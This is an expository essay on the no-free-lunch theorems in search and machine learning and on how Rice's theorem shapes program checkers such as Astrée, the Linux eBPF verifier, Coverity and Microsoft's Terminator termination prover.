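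More generally, small changes to a solution usually change its value only a little. Shuffling the values among solutions destroys this pattern, so a set of functions that all have it can't be closed under permutation. Many search methods rely on the pattern when they look for better solutions near good ones.

Specific examples like the travelling salesman are better evidence than the more general argument that closed sets are rare, because real problems are not drawn at random. Igel and Toussaint calculated that a randomly chosen set of functions is almost never closed. Even among the eight functions in the table, only 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets are closed, and the share shrinks rapidly for larger problems. Whitley and Watson objected that any particular set is extremely unlikely to come up in a random draw, including the set of problems people care about.

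Showing that a set of functions isn't closed under permutation proves only that some methods can beat others on it, not that any particular method is good. For example, swapping the best and worst values of a function that a method optimises easily produces a function that is almost as simple, but on which the method moves away from the best setting. Users still have to assume that they will rarely meet such functions.

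### The theorem for learning

A machine learning system has to predict labels for inputs it was not trained on. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the learning version of the theorem as a counting argument. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and we have observed the labels of m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, these functions are split evenly among the k labels, with k^(n−m−1) functions for each label.

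In their example, the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and someone observes that 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8 and 11 has the label 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, including about 15 quintillion for each possible label of 0. Most people would guess that 0 has the label 0, because the rule "leave the number unchanged" fits. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19 so that 18 is followed by 0, also fits, and it gives 0 the label 9.

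Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a simple example to show that all prediction methods have the same average accuracy across all possible histories. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous days. Since each bowl is either tasty or not, there are eight possible histories. Any method is right every time in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the remaining one. This includes a method that expects each day to be the opposite of the day before.

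Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this depends on giving every possible history the same probability, which amounts to assuming that each observation is a coin toss, so nobody can learn anything from earlier ones. They accept the weaker conclusion that no method working from data alone succeeds in every situation. Every such method has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favour some explanations of the data over others.

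This conclusion is older than the theorems. David Hume made a philosophical version of the argument in the eighteenth century, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program without bias cannot generalise.

### Metaphor-based algorithms

The search theorem is best known among researchers who work on metaheuristics, general strategies for finding good solutions when exact methods are too slow. Some early metaheuristics borrowed useful ideas from nature. Simulated annealing, from 1983, imitates the way atoms settle as hot metal cools. It sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less and less often as the search goes on.

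Researchers have since published more than 500 algorithms based on metaphors such as wolves, musicians and zombies, according to Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo in *Beyond metaphors* (2026). In an earlier paper, *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (2022), the same three researchers rewrote these six popular examples in standard terms and found no new ideas in any of them. The grey wolf optimizer works like particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The antlion optimizer of 2015 is nearly the same as a method that was about 35 years old. The paper that introduced the grey wolf optimizer had 8,468 citations by June 2022.

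Papers of this kind often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as their justification. The antlion paper states that "the so-called No Free Lunch theorem allows researchers to propose new algorithms". A 2021 paper makes a similar argument, adding that "The door is still open", and presents an algorithm based on Ali Baba and the forty thieves.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to expect a new algorithm to be an improvement, although people who cite it to justify one seem to reason that if no algorithm is best at everything, there is always room for another. Averaged over all functions, the new algorithm ties with random search, so the theorem would justify random search equally well. For the smaller set of problems that people want to solve, the theorem usually doesn't apply.

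Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also object that several of these algorithms were designed for continuous problems, where a setting can be any number in a range, and that the theorem doesn't hold for such problems. This objection is weaker, because other mathematicians have proved a similar result for continuous problems and a computer can represent only finitely many numbers.

In *A Literature Review and Critical Analysis of Metaheuristics Recently Developed*, Velasco, Guerrero and Hospitaler (2023) collected 111 papers from 2022 that proposed new, combined or improved algorithms, and found that only 43% mentioned the no-free-lunch theorem. They describe the theorem as a significant result "ignored by most of the studies where new algorithms are presented".

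The two complaints are compatible. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues object to how authors use the theorem, while Velasco and colleagues object mainly to how many leave it out. Velasco and colleagues also report that the papers that did mention it, about 48, described it incompletely or misused it to support new algorithms, so by their account hardly any papers in the sample used the theorem properly.

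The other 57% were less clearly wrong to leave it out. Velasco and colleagues think the theorem casts doubt on the excellent results that nearly all these papers report, because an algorithm that does well on some problems must do badly on others. They point to the whale optimization algorithm, whose creators called it very competitive. Other researchers published at least seven improved versions in 2022 alone, and several of them complained that the original got stuck on mediocre solutions.

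The theorem implies only that an algorithm that does better than average on some functions must do worse on others, and those others may be functions that nobody will ever want to optimise. A handful of test problems is such a small share of all possible functions that the theorem doesn't limit how well an algorithm can do on them. Velasco and colleagues mention a better explanation of uneven performance, from a study by Jakub Kudela. Many standard test problems have their best solution in the middle of the search space, so an algorithm that tends to drift towards the middle does well on them and may do badly elsewhere.

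### The case for ignoring the theorem

McDermott argues that researchers can usually ignore the theorem. By February 2018 the 1995 report and the 1997 article together had over 7,000 citations, but he could not find a case where anyone had used the theorem or its refinements to demonstrate a limit on performance in practice. He suspects that many authors cite it only in case a reviewer brings it up.

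McDermott mainly objects to the common paraphrase that an algorithm must be tailored to its problem domain. People usually take a domain to be an area of application, such as planning delivery routes, but in the theorem it can be any set of functions, and those on which an algorithm beats random search may come from many areas. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters good solutions to make new ones, suits the many problems where similar solutions have similar values, without being tailored to any one area. It does worse than random search on deceptive functions, where the pattern leads it away from the best solutions, and about as well on functions with no pattern, which are far more numerous. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single algorithm that beats random search on every real problem, although McDermott thinks experience makes this unlikely.

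McDermott also argues that researchers do not even need to check whether their problems have structure. Living things could only have evolved in a world with regularities they could exploit, he reasons, so our existence is evidence that our problems have structure. This is the weakest part of his case, because a world regular enough for life might still contain plenty of engineering problems that defeat a particular algorithm. He himself says that researchers need evidence before they claim that good results will carry over to new problems, and his other arguments are enough to show that the theorem is seldom an obstacle.

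McDermott credits the theorem with correcting a real mistake. Before it appeared, some researchers hoped that a robust method like a genetic algorithm would beat random search on all problems, though by less than a specialised method would on its own problems. David Goldberg's well-known 1989 textbook included a diagram of this idea. McDermott says that people who make the claim literally would now look like cranks, and that the theorem is a reminder to specify which problems are meant when calling one algorithm better than another. This is a change in what researchers disclose, though apparently not a widespread one, given what Velasco and colleagues found.

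The theorem seems to justify the growth in metaphor-based algorithms rather than cause it. These algorithms were popular before 1995, and *Beyond metaphors* blames their later growth on pressure to publish work that seems new. Most of the 2022 papers also do not mention the theorem.

Attempts to limit the number of new algorithms did not rely on the theorem either. In 2022 more than 90 researchers signed an open letter in the journal *Swarm Intelligence*, asking editors to reject papers whose only contribution is a new metaphor. They complained of confusing vocabulary, recycled ideas and unfair experiments, and did not mention no free lunch. A few journals, including *Swarm Intelligence*, had already tightened their rules. But according to *Beyond metaphors*, the number of such algorithms has kept growing steadily since the letter. Metaphors may be a smaller part of the problem than before,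 since 65% of the algorithms in the 2022 sample were modified versions of existing ones and only 19% had a new metaphor.

### The turn to automatic design

*Beyond metaphors* calls for researchers to stop designing these algorithms by hand. In automatic design, a researcher supplies a library of components and rules for combining them. A program then tries many combinations on sample problems and keeps those that work best. Some newer systems use a large language model to write the algorithms. One of them, LLaMEA, has produced optimisers that outperform leading human designs.

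In a 1976 article, John Rice (not the Rice of Rice's theorem) described the task of matching algorithms to problems, about twenty years before Wolpert and Macready published their theorem. The theorem could still have inspired later efforts to have a computer find a suitable algorithm for each kind of problem, since it implies that no algorithm is best for all of them. Kate Smith-Miles cited it in 2009 in favour of studying a problem's characteristics before choosing an algorithm, but she also drew on Rice's article.

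*Beyond metaphors* argues for automatic design without relying on the theorem. Designing by hand is slow and error-prone, and designers often can't explain their choices afterwards, which is reason enough to automate. Taken literally, the theorem slightly weakens the case for automatic design, because an automatically designed algorithm also performs the same as random search when averaged over all possible functions. The approach works only if the sample problems resemble the ones that come later. The theorem probably encouraged some researchers to think about matching algorithms to problems, but there is little sign that it caused the turn to automation.

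### General-purpose models

Machine learning engineers have moved towards using the same kinds of model for many problems, although people have often taken the theorem to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specialised model. To recognise objects in images, engineers once designed features by hand, such as the directions of edges in each part of a picture. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, replaced these features. Transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, have since replaced many convolutional networks, and engineers also use them for text and tables.

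In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain how one model can do well in many fields despite the theorem. Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all possible data is incompressible because there are too few short programs. At most about one string of bits in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over data with no pattern, whereas real data is usually very compressible. If real problems in different fields share a tendency towards simplicity, a model with the same tendency can do well on many of them.

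In one experiment, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks predicted the labels well, although they should be a poor choice for images whose neighbouring pixels have no special relationship. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

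Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their shortest formula got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences most strongly. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text, so the researchers also used untrained GPT-2 models with random weights to generate sequences of ten binary digits. These models still produced repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance, so at least part of the bias towards simplicity comes from the models' design.

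The researchers also answer the claim that a human expert has to pick the right model for each dataset. Suppose a program tries 100 million models and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99% probability, that model's error rate on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error rate. Choosing automatically from a huge list is therefore fairly safe, although the list may not contain a good model.

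The experiments show that models can have a useful bias outside the field they were designed for. They don't show that a general-purpose model is the best choice for every task, and beating random labels is a fairly easy test. They also don't contradict the theorem, because a preference for simple explanations is itself an inductive bias, and a model with such a bias must do worse than chance on some other functions.

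*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) drops the assumption of uniform data in another way. Large models can overfit, doing much better on their training data than on new data. Suzuki and Wang prove a limit on this gap that depends on the amount of training data and the data's Rényi entropy, but not on the size of the model. Rényi entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible examples. Its exponential is N when N examples are equally likely, and smaller when a few of them are much more common than the rest. The paper also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven data, which shows that successful learning needs a number of training examples on the order of this exponential.

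This helps explain a 2017 experiment in which networks that did well on real images overfitted badly when researchers replaced the labels with random ones. The networks were the same, but the random labels raised the entropy. The requirement is probably much too pessimistic for text, however, because language models learn from far fewer passages than the vast number that are plausible. A worst-case result has to allow for labels with no pattern, but text has plenty of patterns.

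None of this suggests that the theorem affected which models people built. Engineers were using convolutional networks by 1989, before the theorem appeared, because the networks worked well on images. They later moved to transformers for a similar reason, even though the theorem as usually paraphrased was a reason not to. Goldblum and colleagues complain that people often cite the theorem as proof that much of machine learning cannot be automated. If this discouraged anyone, it did not stop the field.

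### What a learning method can guarantee

The theorem raises a puzzle for theorists, because textbooks also contain proofs that standard learning methods work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this puzzle by distinguishing two ways to think of a method. The theorem treats a learning method as something that takes in data and outputs predictions, but many standard methods also need a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

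Under the textbook guarantees, if that set isn't too large for the amount of data, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new data as the best rule in the set, whatever process produced the data. Picking the rule with the most training errors has no such guarantee, so we have a reason to prefer the first method even though the two tie in Wolpert's average.

The example with the numbers from 0 to 18 shows that the guarantee doesn't determine which set of rules to choose. There are 19 × 19 = 361 rules of the form ax + b, including the rule that leaves every number unchanged. There are also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the strange one that sends 0 to 9. The sets are equally small, so the guarantee covers both. If the true rule is in the first set, a user who chose the second will do badly, and vice versa. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes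 the general point that a method can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the theorem also applies when we try to learn from experience which models work, for example by favouring simple rules because they have served us well before. Suppose someone has seen the complete solutions to a thousand earlier problems. Counting as before, the solution to the next problem could still be any function, and each one occurs in equally many possible continuations.

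A toy model of evolution illustrates the no-free-lunch result. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function and dies if it gives the wrong answer to the day's question. If the population starts with every function in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on day four. Selection helps only if the starting population already favours some functions, as it might if simple chemical processes are more common than complicated ones.

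They therefore ask Goldblum and colleagues to define "simple". The length of the shortest program for a function depends on the programming language, and any function has a short program in some language. The same difficulty arises when someone tries to infer a person's values from their behaviour.

Their own proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964 that combines the predictions of all possible programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits after giving probability p to what happens. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence well, the combination gives that sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability the program gave it. The combination's total loss is therefore at most 100 bits greater than the program's, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most a ten-thousandth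 of a bit per prediction.

The difference can be large if the rival program is long, as a program full of expert knowledge would be. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the reference computer access to everything the observer already has, which they call an "information vantage point". For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but an observer with an internet connection can download it with a short command, so the play counts as simple for that observer. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can then do substantially better only if its code contains information about the coming data that the observer lacked. Someone who already has next year's football results can write such a program, but nobody can produce one through programming skill alone.

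This is a good reason not to use a different method, but it doesn't show that the predictions will be accurate, as Ebtekar and colleagues accept. If the world stopped following any pattern tomorrow, their method would fail along with every other available method. In this respect their guarantee is like those that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, except that the set of rivals includes every program we could realistically write.

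No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that large neural networks roughly approximate it, and cite as preliminary evidence experiments in which researchers trained networks on the output of random programs. They hope that developers will use their result as a target for general-purpose systems, but developers were already building such systems without it.

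## Rice's theorem and the design of program checkers

The obstacle to exact Solomonoff induction is the halting problem, the task of determining, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem has no general solution, and in 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same is true of almost every question about what programs compute. Software companies, aircraft makers and Linux developers all rely on program checkers, which look for faults in a program without running it, despite the limits that Rice's theorem places on such tools.

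### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program called Halts could take the text of any program and an input for it, and always report correctly whether the program would stop on that input. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't.

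Suppose we run Contrary on its own text. If it stops, Halts must have returned yes, so Contrary loops forever. If it loops forever, Halts must have returned no, so Contrary stops. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can write Halts.

Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property concerns what programs compute if any two programs that stop on the same inputs, and give the same outputs for them, either both have it or both lack it. One example is never outputting a negative number. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

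The proof shows that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Let Stuck be a program that never stops on any input, and suppose that Stuck lacks the property. Let Model be a program that has it. To find out whether a program P stops on an input w, we write a new program that takes an input x and does two things:

1. It runs P on w and ignores the result.
2. It runs Model on x and outputs the result.

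If P stops on w, the new program gives the same outputs as Model, so it has the property. If P doesn't stop on w, the new program never reaches its second step, so it behaves like Stuck and lacks the property. We could therefore use a procedure that decided the property to find out whether P stops on w, without running the new program.

If Stuck has the property, we choose a Model that lacks it and swap the answers. For example, Stuck never outputs a negative number because it never outputs anything, so Model could be a program that always outputs −1. The same construction works for runtime faults such as dividing by zero: we add guards to any divisions in P, then make the second step divide by zero.

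### What the theorem leaves open

Questions about a program's text are often easy to answer. For example, a tool can count the program's lines or list its loops. A tool can also check whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for up to that many steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this last question because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds.

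Programmers can also use a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed number of passes, so every program stops. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that people often write real programs in a way that makes it easy to see that they halt. Other questions can stay undecidable even in a restricted language, such as whether a program that accepts whole numbers of any size always outputs 0.

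The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. But even 100 bytes of memory have 2^800 possible states, which is more than 10^240, so this exception is rarely useful.

Finally, a checker can answer "don't know". A checker that always did so would never be wrong but would be useless, so builders try to make the answer rare on programs that people actually write. (Recent claims that AI alignment is undecidable likewise concern all possible programs, not just the ones in use.) Builders must also decide how to treat the answer. A sound checker treats it as a fault, so it never passes a program that has the fault it looks for, but it also raises false alarms. Other checkers let doubtful code pass, so they miss some faults.

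### Accepting false alarms

Most sound checkers use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The checker goes through the program, tracking a rough description of each variable instead of its value. In the simplest version, it records only whether each variable is negative, zero or positive. The example below uses this version to look for divisions by zero in a five-line program, assuming exact arithmetic.

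| Line | Program | What the checker records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = number of items in a list | n is zero or positive |
| 2 | a = n + 1 | a is positive |
| 3 | b = 100 / a | b is positive, and the division is safe |
| 4 | c = a − n | c could have any sign |
| 5 | d = 100 / c | alarm: c might be zero |

The checker proves that line 3 is safe for lists of every length, which testing could not do. The alarm on line 5 is false, because c is always 1. The checker has recorded the signs of a and n but not that a is one more than n, and subtracting one positive number from another can give any sign.

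For a loop, the checker combines the signs from before the loop with those after one pass, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each variable's description can become vaguer only a few times, so the checker always finishes, even if the program would run forever. More detailed descriptions, such as ranges of numbers, could keep growing without end, from 0–1 to 0–2 to 0–3 and so on, so the checker eventually jumps to a description like "0 or more".

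Astrée, an analyser developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, applies this method to C programs that control machines. It looks for errors such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array and producing numbers too large to store. According to *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs with Union Types*, it finds all such errors but may also report false ones. One of its more detailed descriptions, called octagons, gives bounds on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. This would remove the false alarm on line 5 by recording that a − n equals 1.

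In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that the analysis of its 132,000 lines took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot (2007) wrote that the equivalent software for the larger A380 had grown to a million lines, and gave this as one reason the industry needed new tools.

The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even a small number of false alarms must be reduced to zero, for both safety and industrial reasons. Astrée's developers added and refined descriptions until no false alarms remained on a family of Airbus programs, as *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) explains. For example, they added one for the digital filters that are common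 in control software.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because Astrée is precise only on the kind of program its developers tuned it for. It doesn't accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running, but embedded software seldom does either. On most other C programs, it is too slow or raises too many alarms. It can also need human help, such as the directives described in Kastner (2010), which users can add to remove the remaining false alarms. So Astrée combines several ways around the theorem, and its success owes a lot to how regular flight control software is.

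### Restricting programs in the Linux kernel

Linux takes a stricter approach with eBPF, which lets administrators add small programs to the running kernel, the core of the operating system. They use these programs to filter network traffic, monitor the machine and schedule tasks. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole computer, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks every program before it runs. The verifier follows each path through the program, recording the possible values of each variable and whether it holds a number or a memory address.

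The number of paths can double with each yes-or-no branch, so 20 independent branches give about a million paths. The verifier skips paths that reach a state it has already found safe, and it rejects a program if it has to examine more than a million instructions. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists other limits and says that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

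Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. Programmers worked around this by having the compiler, which translates their code into instructions, write out each pass separately. Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops, which the verifier checks by going through every pass. In an example from eBPF Docs, checking a loop with 20 instructions and a few branches that runs up to 100 times uses a few thousand of the million instructions allowed. At that rate, a loop with 100,000 passes would exceed the limit, even though it obviously stops. The kernel developer Starovoitov noted in the code for bounded loops that his method might not recognise every infinite loop. If it misses one, the instruction limit ends the check and the kernel rejects the program.

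The verifier rejects many safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 changes in popular eBPF projects where developers had rewritten a safe program to get it accepted. In 27 cases they had to simplify the program or split it up to stay within the verifier's limits. The design of a cache called BMC needed only two programs, but its developers had to divide it into seven. In other cases developers had to get the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier could analyze.

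In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's tests, and reproduced 235 of the rejections on one recent version of Linux. The program had a bug in 191 of these. In the other 44, the programmer's code was correct, and the fix was in the compiler in 18 cases, the machine's setup in 14 and the verifier in 12.

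In one of the compiler cases, a safe program failed verification. The program finds part of a network packet in one of two ways, depending on the type of packet, checks that this part lies inside the packet, and then reads from it. The compiler merged the two branches in a way that made the verifier treat the address as an ordinary number, so the verifier rejected the read.

At most 30 of the 235 rejections, the compiler and verifier cases, are therefore false alarms of the kind that Rice's theorem makes unavoidable. The theorem doesn't force any particular false alarm, since a better verifier could accept each of these programs. We also can't infer from this share how often false alarms happen in everyday work. People are more likely to report a rejection that puzzles them, which raises the share, while the kernel's tests include programs that developers wrote to be rejected, which lowers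 it.

Programmers may have more trouble with the verifier's error messages than with its false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of rejections returned the same generic error code, and one message had nine different causes. The message gives the point where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is often earlier in the program. Their tool, bpfix, works back through the verifier's log to find where the verifier lost a fact it needed. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 of 75 faulty programs at the first attempt when given bpfix's explanation, compared with 22 when given the raw log.

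Jia and colleagues propose removing the verifier. In their system, Rex, programmers write in a safe subset of the language Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. A timer stops any program that runs too long, and Rex then releases the resources the program was using. Rex therefore doesn't need to determine before a program runs whether it will stop. Rust's compiler also rejects some safe programs, but its error messages refer to the code that the programmer wrote. The drawback is that the kernel has to trust a large compiler.

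The eBPF verifier is designed to be sound, but its code can have bugs that are unrelated to Rice's theorem. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) examined known security flaws in eBPF and found that those in the verifier tend to be errors in determining whether a program is safe.

### Accepting missed faults

Most commercial checkers are not sound. Coverity began selling a checker in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes its developers' experience. They tried to find as many errors as possible with few false alarms, and did not try to prove that a program has none. For example, the checker looks for code that locks a resource and never unlocks it. It could skip any part of a program, even an entire file, that was too hard to analyse or caused too many false alarms.

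Coverity's developers chose what to check largely based on how customers behaved. If more than about 30% of the reports were false, people began to ignore the tool and dismiss true reports too, so the company aimed for less than 20%. When it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

Users also tended to call a report false if they did not understand it. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which happen when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, because its developers could find these errors without much trouble but could not explain them to many users.

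Running time was another constraint. Most customers ran the checker overnight and wanted it to finish within 12 hours, so it had to check at least 1,400 lines a minute. Even if Rice's theorem had allowed a perfect method, one that took a week would have been useless to them.

By 2015 this approach was normal. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) wrote that every realistic whole-program checker they knew of was deliberately unsound in some way. They contrasted these checkers, which follow data through all parts of a program at once, with type systems, which can check each part separately.

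"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" proposed the word "soundy" for checkers that handle most of a language soundly but deliberately ignore a few difficult features. One such feature is JavaScript's eval command, which runs text as code. The program may not construct that text until it is running, so a sound checker would have to assume that the text could do anything, which would make almost every later line look suspicious. Many checkers therefore assume that eval does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. Most large JavaScript programs use eval at least occasionally, so this assumption can cause checkers to miss real faults.

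Livshits and colleagues had in mind tools for ordinary programs in a mainstream language. Astrée is sound, and Airbus uses it on entire programs, but it does not contradict their claim because it leaves out parts of C that ordinary programs need.

Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to state clearly which features their tools ignore and to test how much this matters, but not to make the tools sound. They asked for this because published papers often mentioned such gaps only in passing, and a reader could easily conclude that a tool was sound when it had skipped most of the program.

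### Asking people for help

A checker can also rely on programmers to supply the difficult part of the argument through annotations, which are notes in the code that the checker uses. The most important kind for loops is an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. If a loop adds up a list of prices, a suitable invariant is that after i passes, the total equals the sum of the first i prices. The checker only has to confirm that this is true at the start and that each pass keeps it true. The total must then be right when the loop reaches the end of the list.

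Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. *Verifying loops* (2010), a blog post from a maker of program checkers, says that invariants that are both correct and strong enough can be hard to write. Coverity avoided annotations as far as possible because they mean more work for customers.

With a proof assistant, people write a complete mathematical proof that a program is correct, and the assistant checks every step. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a computer can always check a finished proof even though no method can find one for every correct program. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers completed their proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

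People can also use a proof assistant to verify a checker. Hurd used one to verify the method behind Terminator, a Microsoft tool that tries to prove that programs stop. He showed that whenever the method succeeds, the program does stop. His proof covers his mathematical description of the method, but not Microsoft's code.

### What the theorem caused

Each of these systems gives up something that no checker can have in full under Rice's theorem, but builders mostly give other reasons for the compromise. Livshits and colleagues, who do not mention undecidability, say that tool builders know how to handle the difficult features soundly, but that doing so would make a checker too slow or too imprecise to be useful. Coverity's developers write about impatient customers and confusing reports. Textbooks on program analysis, by contrast, often open with the theorem to explain why checkers have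 to approximate.

Program checkers would have to approximate even where Rice's theorem doesn't apply. If every program had a fixed amount of memory, the properties that checkers look for would be decidable in principle, but there would still be far too many states to examine one by one.

Type checking, the most widely used kind of sound checking, may also have developed independently of Rice's theorem. A compiler for a typed language will reject a program containing a line that adds a number to a word. If that line would never run, the rejection is a false alarm of the kind the theorem makes unavoidable. But banning a whole class of expressions to exclude the harmful ones is an older idea than Rice's or Turing's work. Bertrand Russell did this in 1908 with his theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of logic but also banned some harmless expressions. Compiler writers also had a practical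 reason for such bans, since a simple rule is quick to check and easy for programmers to learn.

eBPF is the best candidate for a design that the theorem redirected, because its developers banned loops for years and still limit them. Some people who follow its development think about it in terms of what is computable. When Linux began to allow bounded loops, one reader joked in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019) that eBPF was now Turing complete, meaning that it could express any computation. Another replied that the halting problem made this impossible, given the verifier. The same reader later pointed out that the verifier always stops because it gives up after a million instructions.

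The most useful comment in that discussion was that Turing completeness is a distraction. Engineers need a program to finish in milliseconds, so one that takes years is as bad as one that never stops. The kernel would need a limit on running time even if the halting problem were solvable. Rice's theorem may have made the original ban on loops seem natural, but the need to limit running time explains the ban equally well. For program checkers in general, the theorem looks more like a justification for their design than a cause of it.

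### Whether the halting problem discouraged work on termination

The theorem could also have had the opposite effect, by stopping people from building tools that it does not rule out. Byron Cook, who led the Terminator project, said that Turing's proof "in some sense" had "scared people off" building a practical tool to prove that large programs stop (Stix 2006, *Send in the Terminator*).

Others had similar experiences. In *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalled that unsolvability seemed "an insurmountable wall" when he first encountered it as a graduate student. *Verifying loops* reports that when its author talks about proving that loops stop, somebody usually calls the effort a waste of time because of the halting problem.

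Terminator builds on an idea that Turing proposed in 1949. To prove that a loop stops, we find a measure that is always a positive whole number and falls on every pass. Such a measure can't fall forever. But many loops have no simple measure. Suppose a loop runs as long as x and y are both positive whole numbers. Each pass either lowers y by 1, or lowers x by 1 and sets y to whatever number the user types. The loop must stop, because x can fall only so many times and y can fall only so many times in between. No whole-number measure works, though, because the user can always type a number large enough to make the loop run for more passes than the measure's starting value allows.

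Terminator would use x and y as two separate measures. Between any two visits to the top of this loop, either x has fallen or y has. If the loop ran forever, there would be infinitely many visits, and Ramsey's theorem implies that some infinite series of them would have the same variable falling from each visit to the next. A positive whole number can't keep falling forever, so the loop stops.

Terminator has to check this over any number of passes, not just single ones, which is the hard part. If x and y start at 2 and 1, a loop could swap them forever, although one of them falls on every pass. Terminator starts with no measures and searches for a path around the loop that its measures don't cover. When it finds one, it looks for a measure that falls along that path, adds it to the list and searches again. If it can't find such a measure, it reports a possible bug.

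In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006), Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko tested Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers, which let Windows control hardware such as printers. Terminator found eight bugs that Microsoft's developers confirmed. One was in a driver that reads data from a serial port and loops until it has received enough bytes. If another driver reported success but delivered no bytes, the loop could run forever.

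The tool also reported 65 false bugs, so 89% of its reports were false, far above the level at which Coverity's customers stopped paying attention. Most of the false reports came from loops that step through linked lists, where each item stores the address of the next, and developers could usually recognise them easily. Terminator fully proved seven of the 16 drivers with no confirmed bug. The largest driver, at 35,000 lines, took 44 hours.

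Cook nonetheless predicted that Terminator might eventually find proofs for 99.9% of the commercial programs that finish. Patrick Cousot told Stix he expected it to work only for a limited set of applications, and doubted it could handle hard cases involving decimal numbers or programs that run at the same time. The first results fell far short of Cook's figure, but they showed that the halting problem did not make such a tool impossible.

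It is less clear that the halting problem caused the delay, because the field as a whole had not given up on proving termination. Cook and colleagues describe automatic termination proofs as a research topic that goes back to Turing and earlier, and they cite work on several specialised kinds of program. Researchers have held a regular competition for termination provers since 2004, two years before Terminator appeared.

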